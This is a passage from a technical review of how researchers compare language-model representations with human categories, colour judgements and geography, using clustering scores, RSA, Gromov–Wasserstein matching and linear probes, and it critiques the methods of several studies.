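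Both corrections calculate chance agreement with the group sizes held fixed. Gates and Ahn object that k-means fixes only the number of groups, and that their sizes can vary a great deal from run to run. They also argue that the known categories should stay fixed while only the clustering varies. There are seven ways to divide the four towns into two groups, of which three make two pairs and four leave one town alone. Averaged over these seven, the Rand index with the true groups is 0.52 instead of 0.5, and P's adjusted score moves from 0 to −0.05. The difference is small here, but in Gates and Ahn's larger examples the choice of baseline could change which clusterings counted as most similar. More elaborate baselines can cause other problems. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, constructed a case in which a baseline that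 depends on the data produces an adjusted score that can never be positive.

### Good order with bad groups, and the reverse

Model P gets the order of distances almost right (Kendall's tau is 0.87), but its single-linkage clusters match the true groups no better than chance. Model Q, which puts a, b, c and d at 1, 0, 8 and 5, has the opposite problem. Its shortest distances are ab (1) and cd (3), so both algorithms recover the true groups, but its tau is only 0.2.

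| | Positions of a, b, c, d | Tau | ARI, single linkage | ARI, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0, 1, 4.2, 8 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Q | 1, 0, 8, 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

Q uses the same positions as the real road, 0, 1, 5 and 8, so a comparison of the two shapes without labels would show a perfect fit. But a and b have swapped places, and so have c and d. A group test can't detect this, because swapping two members of a group doesn't change the group. The error would matter to anyone who relied on the distances, because b and c are the closest pair on opposite sides of the gap on the real road, but the farthest apart of all pairs in Q.

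The disagreement between tau and the groups in P may seem odd, since single linkage uses only the order of distances. At each step it merges the two groups with the shortest distance between them. If the network ranks the distances exactly as the world does, with no ties, the merges are the same in both, and the clusters agree for every number of groups. Replacing all distances by their square roots, which left tau at 1, also leaves these clusters unchanged. Single linkage is therefore one of the methods for which the argument of Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar holds.

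A nearly perfect order carries no such guarantee. P's only wrong comparison, bc against cd, happens to decide the second merge.

Adding items does not remove the danger. Suppose a hundred towns lie along a road in three stretches of 33, 34 and 33 towns, each about three kilometres long. The gap after the first stretch is 4 kilometres and the gap after the second is 3.99. Single linkage into two groups cuts at the wider gap, so it separates the first stretch from the other two. Now suppose a network places the middle stretch ten metres closer to the first. The second gap is then wider, so single linkage separates the third stretch instead. Fewer than one in a thousand comparisons between distances are reversed, so tau stays above 0.99, but the ARI drops from 1 to 0.08.

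The clusters changed partly because we asked for two groups when the towns plainly form three. With three groups, single linkage would give the same clusters before and after the shift. K-means can give different clusters even when the order of distances is perfectly preserved, as it did for the points at 0, 10, 21 and 36.

### Do language models sort things as people do?

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) was an early attempt at a large-scale comparison of language models with organised human knowledge. It used a linear map instead of clustering. The human knowledge came from WikiData, a public database that records facts as links between things. Other researchers had already turned these links into vectors. Christiansen and colleagues took 20,000 common English words and used 80 percent of them to fit the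 map from a language model's vectors to the WikiData vectors. For each of the other 4,000 words, they checked whether its WikiData vector was among the 50 nearest to where the map put it.

For the best of the 21 models, a text-embedding model from the GPT-3 series, this worked for more than 60 percent of words, against a chance baseline of 1.25 percent. Larger models mostly did better within each of the four families tested. The success rate was lower for words with several meanings. In one comparison, it was 81 percent for words with a single meaning and about 68 percent for words with four or more. Such words can also cause problems in group tests, because a clustering must put "bat" with either the animals or the sports equipment.

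The result shows that a word's vector holds much information about the word's place in the database. It doesn't show that the model's own clusters match human categories, because the map was fitted to the database, and one of the two kinds of map could reshape the space as well as rotate and rescale it. They also ran RSA, but scored it by the cosine similarity between the two lists of distances. Distances are never negative, so this score is high even for unrelated systems. Two unrelated lists whose distances vary by about 10 percent around their means would score roughly 0.99.

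Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models group items into the same categories as people do. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, in which people had judged how well an item represents its category. For example, a robin is a typical bird and a bat is a very poor one. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters, both from the input layer, where each word has a fixed vector, and from later layers, after the model had processed the word in a short neutral sentence. They then grouped the vectors using k-means, with as many clusters as there were human categories.

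At each model's best layer, the AMI with the human categories averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are *static word vectors* (one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together), did about as well as modern models at their best. In OLMo-7B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, the AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then rose only slowly.

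They report an average AMI of about 0.45 for the input layers, but their detailed results for those layers contain no value above 0.29, and none above 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The evidence for human-like groups therefore comes from the later layers. They chose the best of these using the same categories they scored it against, which raises the result somewhat but could hardly raise it from zero to 0.55.

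Then they looked inside the categories. For each item, they computed how similar its vector was to the vector of its category's name, and correlated this similarity with people's judgments of how typical the item was. The table gives the Spearman correlations for three of the models, with the number of items in each study.

| Model and layer | 1973 study (48) | 1975 study (552) | 1978 study (449) |
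|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, input layer | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, input layer | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for clusters | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Most of the modern models resemble Llama here. The layers that best separate birds from furniture have almost no tendency to place robins closer than penguins to "bird". Like model Q, these real networks have the right groups but the wrong arrangement inside them.

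It is less clear how much this shows about the models. Similarity to the word "bird" is an indirect measure of typicality, since people use a category's name and its members' names in different sentences. The paper also describes its measure inconsistently, because its table captions refer to similarity to the centre of a cluster instead of to the name.

Models can still produce typical members of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of a category and compared their answers with people's first answers. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for a tree and 31 percent of people's. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The first answer isn't quite the same as the most typical one, but a model with no information about typicality would not behave like this. The weak correlations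 are therefore evidence about how certain vectors are arranged, and much weaker evidence about what the model has learned.

Shani and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by adding the information that an item's group gives about which item it is to the average squared distance from the items to their group's centre. Lower scores are better, and clusters from the models scored lower than the human categories.

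But k-means chooses its clusters to keep those squared distances small. Human categories come with no vectors, so their spread has to be measured in a model's vector space, which gives k-means an advantage. We would therefore expect its clusters to get a lower, and so better, score even if the model organised concepts much as people do. Across 13 models, the score also had no detectable correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of language models' ability (correlation −0.20, p = 0.51).

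### Who chose the groups?

In all these tests, the analyst chose the number of clusters and the categories, and could have chosen differently. When set to 34 clusters, k-means will return 34 whether or not the vectors form any groups.

A partial answer is to try different numbers of groups and compare the results. A common guide is the *silhouette*, which compares an item's average distance to the rest of its own group, s, with its average distance to the nearest other group, t. It equals (t − s) divided by the larger of the two, and an item alone in its group gets 0 by convention. For the towns on the real road, the average silhouette is 0.65 with two groups and 0.39 with three ({a, b}, {c} and {d}), so two groups describe the towns better.

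In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) tested this for emotions. They took 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled by human annotators with one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"), and asked seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters what emotion each comment expressed. They clustered the vectors from the last position of the prompt. With 28 clusters, the AMI at the best layer was only 0.17 to 0.21. Of all the cluster counts from 2 to 35, two gave the highest silhouette in all seven models. Those two clusters roughly separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent.

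Agreement with the 28 labels kept rising as Iyer and colleagues added clusters beyond two, and came within 5 percent of its maximum only at 13 to 17. When they merged the labels into seven broader families, three to six clusters were enough to come that close. Comments with different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families. This is what we would expect if the groups were nested. Nested groups have no single correct number, so it makes sense to report a curve of agreement against the number of clusters.

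Linear probes could still recover some of the finer distinctions from the same vectors. They predicted the 28 labels with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.36 to 0.40, which is far from perfect but much better than guessing. A low AMI therefore shows that the labels do not form separate clusters, but the network may still represent them in some other way.

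Technical choices had large effects. In the smallest Llama model, the AMI was 0.11 when Iyer and colleagues fed in the comment alone and 0.17 when they added the question about emotion. It fell from 0.17 to 0.05 when they kept the question but averaged the vectors over the words of the comment. Both changes are larger than the range across the seven models. The family effect was also weaker under average linkage, which merges groups by their mean distance, but that check also changed the distance measure, so the cause is uncertain.

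A claim about the number of clusters can fail under other clustering methods. An earlier paper concluded that the metaphors for time written by many different language models fall into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applied several clustering methods to responses on 12 topics, and every method typically found more than two. On the earlier paper's responses, one method found five clusters and another suggested four. When a language model instead labelled what each metaphor compared time to, one comparison dominated and the others formed a long tail of rare ones, which isn't a useful set of clusters. The data were written answers rather than internal activations, but the same clustering algorithms are used for both.

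If the network only splits the analyst's groups into smaller ones, a different score can help. Suppose a network puts the four towns into {a}, {b} and {c, d}. The ARI is 0.57, although the network's only error is splitting the true group {a, b}. Lippitt and colleagues describe a variant that replaces ½(A + B) in the denominator with the smaller of A and B. It equals 1 whenever one grouping is a subdivision of the other, as it is here. Because this variant is more lenient, it makes sense to report it next to the ordinary ARI.

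The choice of categories is harder to defend than the number of clusters. Matching the clusters better than chance is weak evidence, as it is for RSA, so the categories should also match better than other groupings that could produce the same clusters, such as words of similar length or frequency. The labels may also be poor. Annotators often disagreed about which comments expressed nervousness, so a network that mixes nervousness with fear might separate the two no worse than they did. The category sizes were also very uneven, with 12,823 neutral comments but only 39 labelled as grief, so giving grief its own cluster would have improved the k-means fit very little.

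Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other subjects such as fitness and personal finance. A model could separate these communities by their jargon without representing anything about the conditions they discuss, so they also tested the relations between the groups. They averaged the vectors in each community and used RSA to compare the distances between the averages with a table of which symptoms belong to which community.

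The communities outside mental health have no symptoms in that table, so each is at the maximum distance from every mental-health community. Of the 378 distances between communities, only the 136 within the mental-health set can reflect degrees of shared symptoms. A high correlation over all 378 could therefore come entirely from the split between the two kinds of community. The models' distances also matched the symptom table within the mental-health set, which is more telling, and much of that match remained after controls for emotional tone, writing style and topic.

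## Can each colour be matched to its counterpart from distances alone?

Colour suits a comparison of these tests because psychologists have measured how different colours look from one another to people. CIELAB, a standard colour space, has one coordinate for lightness, one for the position between red and green, and one for the position between blue and yellow. Distances in this space roughly correspond to the differences people see.

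RSA correlates two distance matrices whose rows the researcher has already lined up, red with red and green with green, so the correspondence is *given*. An item-matching test can remove the labels and check whether the distances alone are enough to work out which row matches which. If they are, the correspondence is *discovered*. This test is much harder to pass, and two matrices that correlate well can still fail it.

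### Colour words in older language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. They used a survey in which 51 people each gave a one-word name to 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common words, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips with that name. They then used RSA to compare these averages with the words' vectors from the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In one version, each vector was an average over 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red".

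At the best layer, Kendall's tau was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA, so about 62 percent of the comparisons between distances were in the right order. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation. But fastText, a set of static word vectors, also reached 0.23, so processing the words in context added little. Smaller versions of BERT scored between 0.08 and 0.16.

Much of the agreement between BERT and CIELAB was coarse. In both, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and its farthest included aqua, olive, black and grey, but the order within such clusters did not consistently match. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", fit CIELAB less well, perhaps because such phrases reveal little about what the colour looks like.

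Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Their score was the share of variance the map explained in unseen chips, minus the share explained after randomly shuffling the chips' coordinates. The best layer scored 0.76 in BERT and 0.78 in ELECTRA.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. A chip has no vector of its own, so each chip got the average of the vectors for the names people had given it. Even if the 18 words had random vectors, a linear map could send "red" to a typical red and "orange" to a typical orange. A chip that half the people called red and half called orange would then land between the two, about where it belongs. Apart from the regression's penalty on large weights, this would work with any 18 linearly independent vectors. Swapping the chips' coordinates doesn't test for this, because it breaks the link between names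 and colours. Swapping the vectors among the words would be a better control. Simple statistics of which words occur together reached 0.70 to 0.72, and a very small BERT reached 0.73, which fits this explanation.

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) tested a harder set of about 950,000 colour descriptions invented by users of a website, such as "mysterious skyscape". Each description had its own vector and its own colour, which avoids the problem with averaged names. The fit was generally low, and it fell as the descriptions became more subjective. For BERT, the average regression score was 0.40 for descriptions that contained a colour word and 0.38 for the rest. In a sample of yellows, descriptions involving the sun scored 0.81 and those involving bananas 0.74, but combining both with descriptions involving taxis lowered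 the score to 0.45.

The models did better when Loyola and colleagues asked them to compare two descriptions. After nine examples, a model had to complete a sentence such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper" with one of 81 comparatives. The models often ranked the right one first, even for subjective descriptions. This is less impressive if a few common comparatives, such as "darker", are often correct. Still, it suggests that a model with a poor linear fit to CIELAB may encode some information about how the colours relate.

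### Finding the pairing without labels

*Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport* takes two unlabelled distance matrices and looks for the pairing that best preserves the distances. Let D hold the distances among N items on one side and D′ the distances among N items on the other. The pairing is a table Γ, where Γᵢₖ is the weight on pairing item i with item k, and every row and column adds up to 1/N. The method minimises a quantity called the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

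GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i is matched to k and j is matched to l, the distance from i to j should equal the distance from k to l, and the formula adds a penalty for any difference.

When each of the four towns on the road is paired with its own position in model P, three of the six distances differ by 0.8, so the squared errors add up to 1.92. The next best of the 24 one-to-one pairings swaps a and b, and its squared errors add up to 5.92. The method therefore finds the right partner for every town in P, although single linkage grouped P's towns no better than chance. In model Q, where neighbouring towns have swapped places, the best pairing has no error but matches no town to itself. A low GWD therefore shows that the two shapes agree, but we need the labels afterwards to check whether the right items correspond.

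Gromov–Wasserstein matching is closely related to RSA. Relabelling the items in a one-to-one pairing changes neither the mean nor the spread of the distances, so the pairing with the smallest squared error also has the highest Pearson correlation between the matrices. RSA reports the correlation for the true labels, while Gromov–Wasserstein matching searches for the labelling with the highest correlation. The true labelling passes RSA's significance test if its correlation exceeds that of 95 percent of random shuffles, but matching recovers it only if its correlation exceeds that of every other labelling, of which there are about 10¹⁴⁴ for 93 colours.

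If the network preserves the order of distances perfectly, without ties, the true labelling always has the highest correlation, because the sum of the products of two lists is largest when both are in the same order. A perfect tau therefore guarantees a perfect match, even if the network stretches the distances. If the order is imperfect, a perfect match is no longer guaranteed, and the result also depends on the sizes of the distances.

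No computer can try 10¹⁴⁴ pairings. Programs instead improve a starting table step by step, but they can get stuck at a *local minimum*, a table that no small change improves although a better one exists. A common remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which subtracts ε × H(Γ) from the quantity to be minimised, where H(Γ) = −Σ Γᵢₖ log Γᵢₖ. H is large when each item's weight is spread over many partners, so a large ε gives a less definite pairing that is easier to compute. A small ε allows a nearly one-to-one pairing.

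Researchers also restart the search many times from random tables. They keep the result with the lowest GWD, computed without the entropy term, so the choice doesn't depend on the labels. The entropy term is also optional during the search. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which compared people with multimodal language models, omitted it because the search ran faster and found better matches without it.

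The labels are used only at this stage, to compute the *matching rate*, which is the share of items whose largest weight in Γ falls on their own counterpart. The chance baseline for N items is 1/N.

### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, ran both tests on the same colour data. In that data, 426 people with typical colour vision rated how different two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. Each person rated only some of the pairs among the 93 colours, and the researchers averaged the ratings across people. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate all the pairs on the same scale, writing each colour as a hex code (a six-character code for its red, green and blue values), and averaged five rounds of answers. They used distances in two colour spaces, RGB and LAB (their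 name for CIELAB), as baselines.

For each comparison, they ran the search 500 times, with values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.1. The table compares each system with the human ratings.

| | Spearman's ρ | Matching rate | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% | 1 |

LAB's correlation is close to GPT-4's and clearly higher than GPT-3.5's. But only GPT-4 matches most of the colours, and GPT-3.5 matches more than LAB does.

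LAB can have the better correlation but the worse matching rate because the kind of error matters as well as the amount. For example, a colour wheel might have thirteen equally spaced places for twelve hues, leaving one empty. In people's judgements the empty place lies between hues 12 and 1, and in a network's it lies between hues 3 and 4. If we count the steps around the wheel, 42 of the 66 distances are the same and the other 24 differ by one step, so Pearson's r is 0.94. But the two wheels have the same shape, so turning one by three places makes all the distances agree while pairing every hue with the wrong partner. The mirror image fits equally well and gets two of the twelve hues right.

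Errors like this move many colours together, so a wrong pairing can fit better than the true one. Independent errors in single distances matter less, because each of the 93 colours has 92 distances to the others and the errors partly cancel out across them. LAB's errors may be smaller than GPT-3.5's but more systematic. Simulations by the same group, in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), also show that matching depends on more than the overall correlation. Pairs of structures that all had a correlation of about 0.7 ranged from near-perfect matching to chance.

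Using the same 0-to-7 rating scale as the people may also have helped the GPT models, whereas LAB distances come from a formula with no such ceiling. This difference doesn't affect Spearman's ρ, but the Gromov–Wasserstein formula uses the sizes of the distances. Kawakita and colleagues rescaled every matrix to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't change how the distances are distributed between those limits. The emotion study gave both sides the same distribution of similarities before matching. Doing this for the colours would show how much of LAB's failure comes from the scale.

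Many of GPT-3.5's wrong matches were near misses. Most of the weight in its table fell on the right colour or on similar ones, so the search had found roughly the right orientation. LAB's table showed no such pattern. The matching rate treats pairing a reddish orange with a slightly different orange as no better than pairing it with blue. Top-k scoring, which counts a match as correct if the right colour is among the k best candidates, would give some credit for near misses.

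In the 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues matched one group of 128 people with typical colour vision to another, for 20 random pairs of groups. The average matching rate was 51 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for GPT-4. A rate of around half can therefore result from noise in the ratings, even when both groups see colours in the same way. The difference doesn't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than they agree with each other, because the smaller groups gave noisier averages and the researchers estimated the distances in a different way.

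These tests used GPT-4's answers to colour comparison questions, not its activations. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to its internal vectors and leave open whether those vectors have the same structure. GPT-4 might have learned how people judge colours without arranging its own vectors in that way. It probably did not just apply a standard colour formula to the hex codes, since RGB and LAB distances matched the human ratings poorly. A version of the model shown patches of colour instead of codes gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

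### Near-symmetries and real differences

Matching can also fail when the distances agree perfectly. If twelve hues are evenly spaced on a wheel, 24 pairings preserve all the distances, as they did for the months. A search that chose among these pairings at random would match one hue correctly on average, which is the chance level, even though the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. Real colours are less regular, which makes matching possible. But if they are almost symmetrical, a little noise can make a rotated or reflected pairing fit better than the correct one.

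Groups cause a similar problem. If items form tight clusters that are far apart, the distances between clusters can produce a very high correlation, however the items are arranged within each cluster. Kawakita and colleagues cite a simulation in which coarse categories matched but no individual items did. The simulation comes from *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, which introduced the software they used. Kawakita and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives the correlation as 0.95, and the published version gives it as 0.9. A reader who saw only the correlation would probably expect the items to match.

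A low matching rate can also reflect a real difference. People with red–green colour blindness judge reds and greens to be more alike than other people do. In the 2025 study, the matching rate between groups of colour-blind participants was 57 percent, about the same as between groups with typical vision. Between colour-blind groups and groups with typical vision, the rate was only 3.8 percent, although the correlation was still 0.66 in the pair the paper describes in detail. The lowest GWD was also consistently higher for these mixed pairs than for pairs of the same kind. This suggests a real difference in structure, because a symmetry alone would allow a wrong pairing to fit well.

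A researcher can often separate these explanations by comparing how well the distances match under the true pairing and under the pairing that the search found. If the true pairing gives a better match, the search failed and needs more restarts. If the two match almost equally well, the structure is nearly symmetrical. If the true pairing gives a much worse match, the two sets of distances differ so much that matching them pairs the wrong items.

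Symmetry also limits what a successful match can show about experience. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* discusses an old thought experiment in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa, though both call the tomato red. If this inversion preserved every similarity between colours, both people would give the same similarity ratings, and a perfect matching rate would not reveal the difference. Kawakita and colleagues accept this. They treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience, and draw no conclusion about experience in language models.

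### Newer models and their activations

More recent work has examined the activations of open language models directly, but with each colour description already matched to its colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared CIELAB with the vectors for colour descriptions in five text-only models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The main score, centered kernel alignment, peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 for samples of 122 English descriptions and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer.

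According to the abstract, this peak is in the intermediate layers. In these samples, however, the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models peaked at the input layer, before any processing. At that layer, a description's vector is the average of fixed vectors for its word pieces. Peak scores for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", were also three to four times as high as those for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". Shared words could explain much of this. For example, "dark green" and "light green" share a word, which brings their average vectors closer together, and their colours are usually close too.

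Simple probes still found colour information deeper in the networks. At layer 6, a linear probe on Mistral's vectors separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. This is compatible with a weak match to CIELAB's distances, because a probe needs only one useful direction, while the distances depend on all directions.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, used hex codes and found a different pattern across the layers. In four models from the Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen-3 families, the match to human colour judgements was weak at first, peaked in the early-middle or middle layers and then declined. At the peak layer of Llama-3-8B, a two-dimensional map of the vectors looked like a colour wheel.

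The two studies probably got different results because they used different inputs. Singh and Chopra took the vector at the last position of the prompt, which at the input layer represents only the final piece of the colour code. The model has to combine the digits before that vector can reflect the colour, whereas a colour word already has a useful vector at the input. Both studies used the known pairing of vectors and colours in their tests, so neither shows whether someone could recover that pairing from the activations alone.

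*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared a group test with a distance-order test on image models. The researchers showed eleven networks 330 colours, each as a shaded sphere, and used a model of human colour naming in which a colour can belong partly to several categories. The adjusted Rand index between the networks' clusters and the colours' main categories ranged only from 0.27 to 0.36, with overlapping confidence intervals. The rank correlation between the networks' distances and those based on partial memberships ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Two networks trained to fill in missing parts of images had the highest correlations, and their lead grew after the researchers controlled for distances in CIELAB. The group test alone would have shown little of this difference.

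Researchers have also applied Gromov–Wasserstein matching to image models' activations. Igali and Shamoi describe a 2025 comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who used it alongside RSA on sixteen networks. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, seemed to come closest to the fine detail of people's colour judgements. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applied the matching test to 1,854 everyday objects. For a version of CLIP, 26.2 percent of the objects (about 486) matched their human counterparts, compared with one expected by chance. None matched for a network trained on images alone using the SimCLR method.

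## Do language models hold a map of the Earth or only know which country a place is in?

Geography is easier to test than colour, because the true distance between two cities isn't a matter of judgement. Most researchers have used *linear probes* instead of comparing distances. They train a probe to predict latitude and longitude from a network's vectors for some places, then test it on others. When plotted, the predictions look like a map of the world. But the probe is trained on true coordinates, so the map's layout could come from the probe instead of the network.

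### Training a probe on coordinates

The researcher runs the names of n places through the network and stacks the vectors into a table A, with one row per place. A second table Y holds each place's latitude and longitude. The probe is a table of weights W, chosen to bring AW close to Y. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used *ridge regression*, which minimises

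‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training places. The best weights are W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix.

The usual score on the test places is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true coordinate, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

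### From rough positions to an R² of 0.9

The first results were modest. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences and probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the cities' positions. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, often close enough to get the continent right but not much more. Another probe used the vectors of two countries to predict whether they share a border, and was right 81 to 87 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent when the labels were shuffled. A network can learn which countries share a border without learning where any of them is, so this result doesn't show that the models hold a map.

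Word2Vec's static word vectors did about as well as the language models. A small nonlinear probe that predicted city coordinates from these vectors reduced the error by 67 percent relative to shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 59 percent for the best BERT model and 42 percent for GPT-2.

Gurnee and Tegmark used much larger models and more data. They recorded the vector at the last token (word piece) of the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world. Linear probes predicted the places' latitude and longitude from these vectors with an R² of 0.88 for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Nonlinear probes raised these scores by less than 0.02. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, so the information was available without a prompt for it.

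Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the vectors' first k *principal components*, the directions along which the vectors vary most. As k grew, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R². They infer that a few dominant directions are enough to put places in roughly the right order, and that converting this order into degrees requires the other directions.

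An error of 500 kilometres matters more on the crowded American East Coast than in Siberia, so the researchers added a measure called *proximity error*. For Lyon, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. The average was about 0.07, while random predictions would give 0.5.

### How a code without a map passes

Suppose a network's vector for a place encodes only which country the place is in. Every place in Portugal has the vector (1, 0, 0), every place in Spain (0, 1, 0) and every place in Japan (0, 0, 1). Any two of these vectors are √2 apart, so Portugal is exactly as far from Spain as from Japan. The distances show only whether two places are in the same country.

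A probe can still draw a map from them. The average longitudes of the three countries are roughly −8, −4 and 138 degrees, so the regression settles on

longitude = −8x₁ − 4x₂ + 138x₃

and finds latitude in the same way. Each Portuguese town lands in the middle of Portugal, with Spain next door and Japan far to the east. The network supplied the country, and the regression supplied the position of each country. If someone trained the probe on a false map, with Portugal and Japan exchanged, it would fit just as well after two weights changed places.

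Any linearly independent vectors (none is a weighted sum of the others) would also work, as with the 18 colour words. Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark described the problem themselves, and even expected the model to have a nearly independent feature for each country. They didn't measure how high a score a code made of such features would get.

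### The country-mean predictor

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates, using the same places. The *country-mean predictor* assigns each test place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both with Llama-2-7B's probe.

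The predictor has an advantage because it receives the correct country, while Llama-2 has to infer it from a name. But a perfect map would score 1, only 0.03 or 0.04 more than the predictor, so R² depends very little on anything finer than the country. An R² of 0.88 is therefore equally compatible with a good but noisy map and with a list of countries that contains some mistakes.

Barenholtz tested the two possibilities by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlating what was left. A representation that encoded only each place's country would score 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The older Pythia-2.8B scored 0.20 and 0.12, and averaged GloVe word vectors scored only 0.06 and 0.05.

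In another check, Barenholtz replaced every Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country. This removes all order within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The rise shows that the scatter within countries lowers R² more than the order within them raises it, although part of the rise occurs because averaging by true country also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country.

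### How far do word associations go?

Barenholtz's second comparison was with static word vectors. If the same probe also works on vectors that only summarise which words occur together, a high R² doesn't show that the language model computed anything more. An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. In cells with two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

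| Representation | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

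Barenholtz emphasises that the vectors for whole places match Pythia. They do by R², but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² adds up squared errors, so a few places on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. Pythia's predictions are usually much closer, but some miss by very large distances. Llama-2 does better on every measure. Its median error is 758 kilometres, about the distance from London to Zurich, while the place vectors' median error is 2,448 kilometres, close to the distance from London to Moscow.

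The place vectors also have an advantage, since Barenholtz looked up the right article for each place and the list of places came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz accepts this and treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once we know which place a name refers to.

Names of places farther east had GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of American universities. None of these words refers to a longitude, but closeness to some of them correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

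Even the letters of a place's name give clues to its location. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors only on counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the names. They reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, 0.46 for places in the United States and 0.33 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark's data made this easier because about a quarter of the world names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

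Garg treats the spelling score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the language model covers:

(R² of the probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

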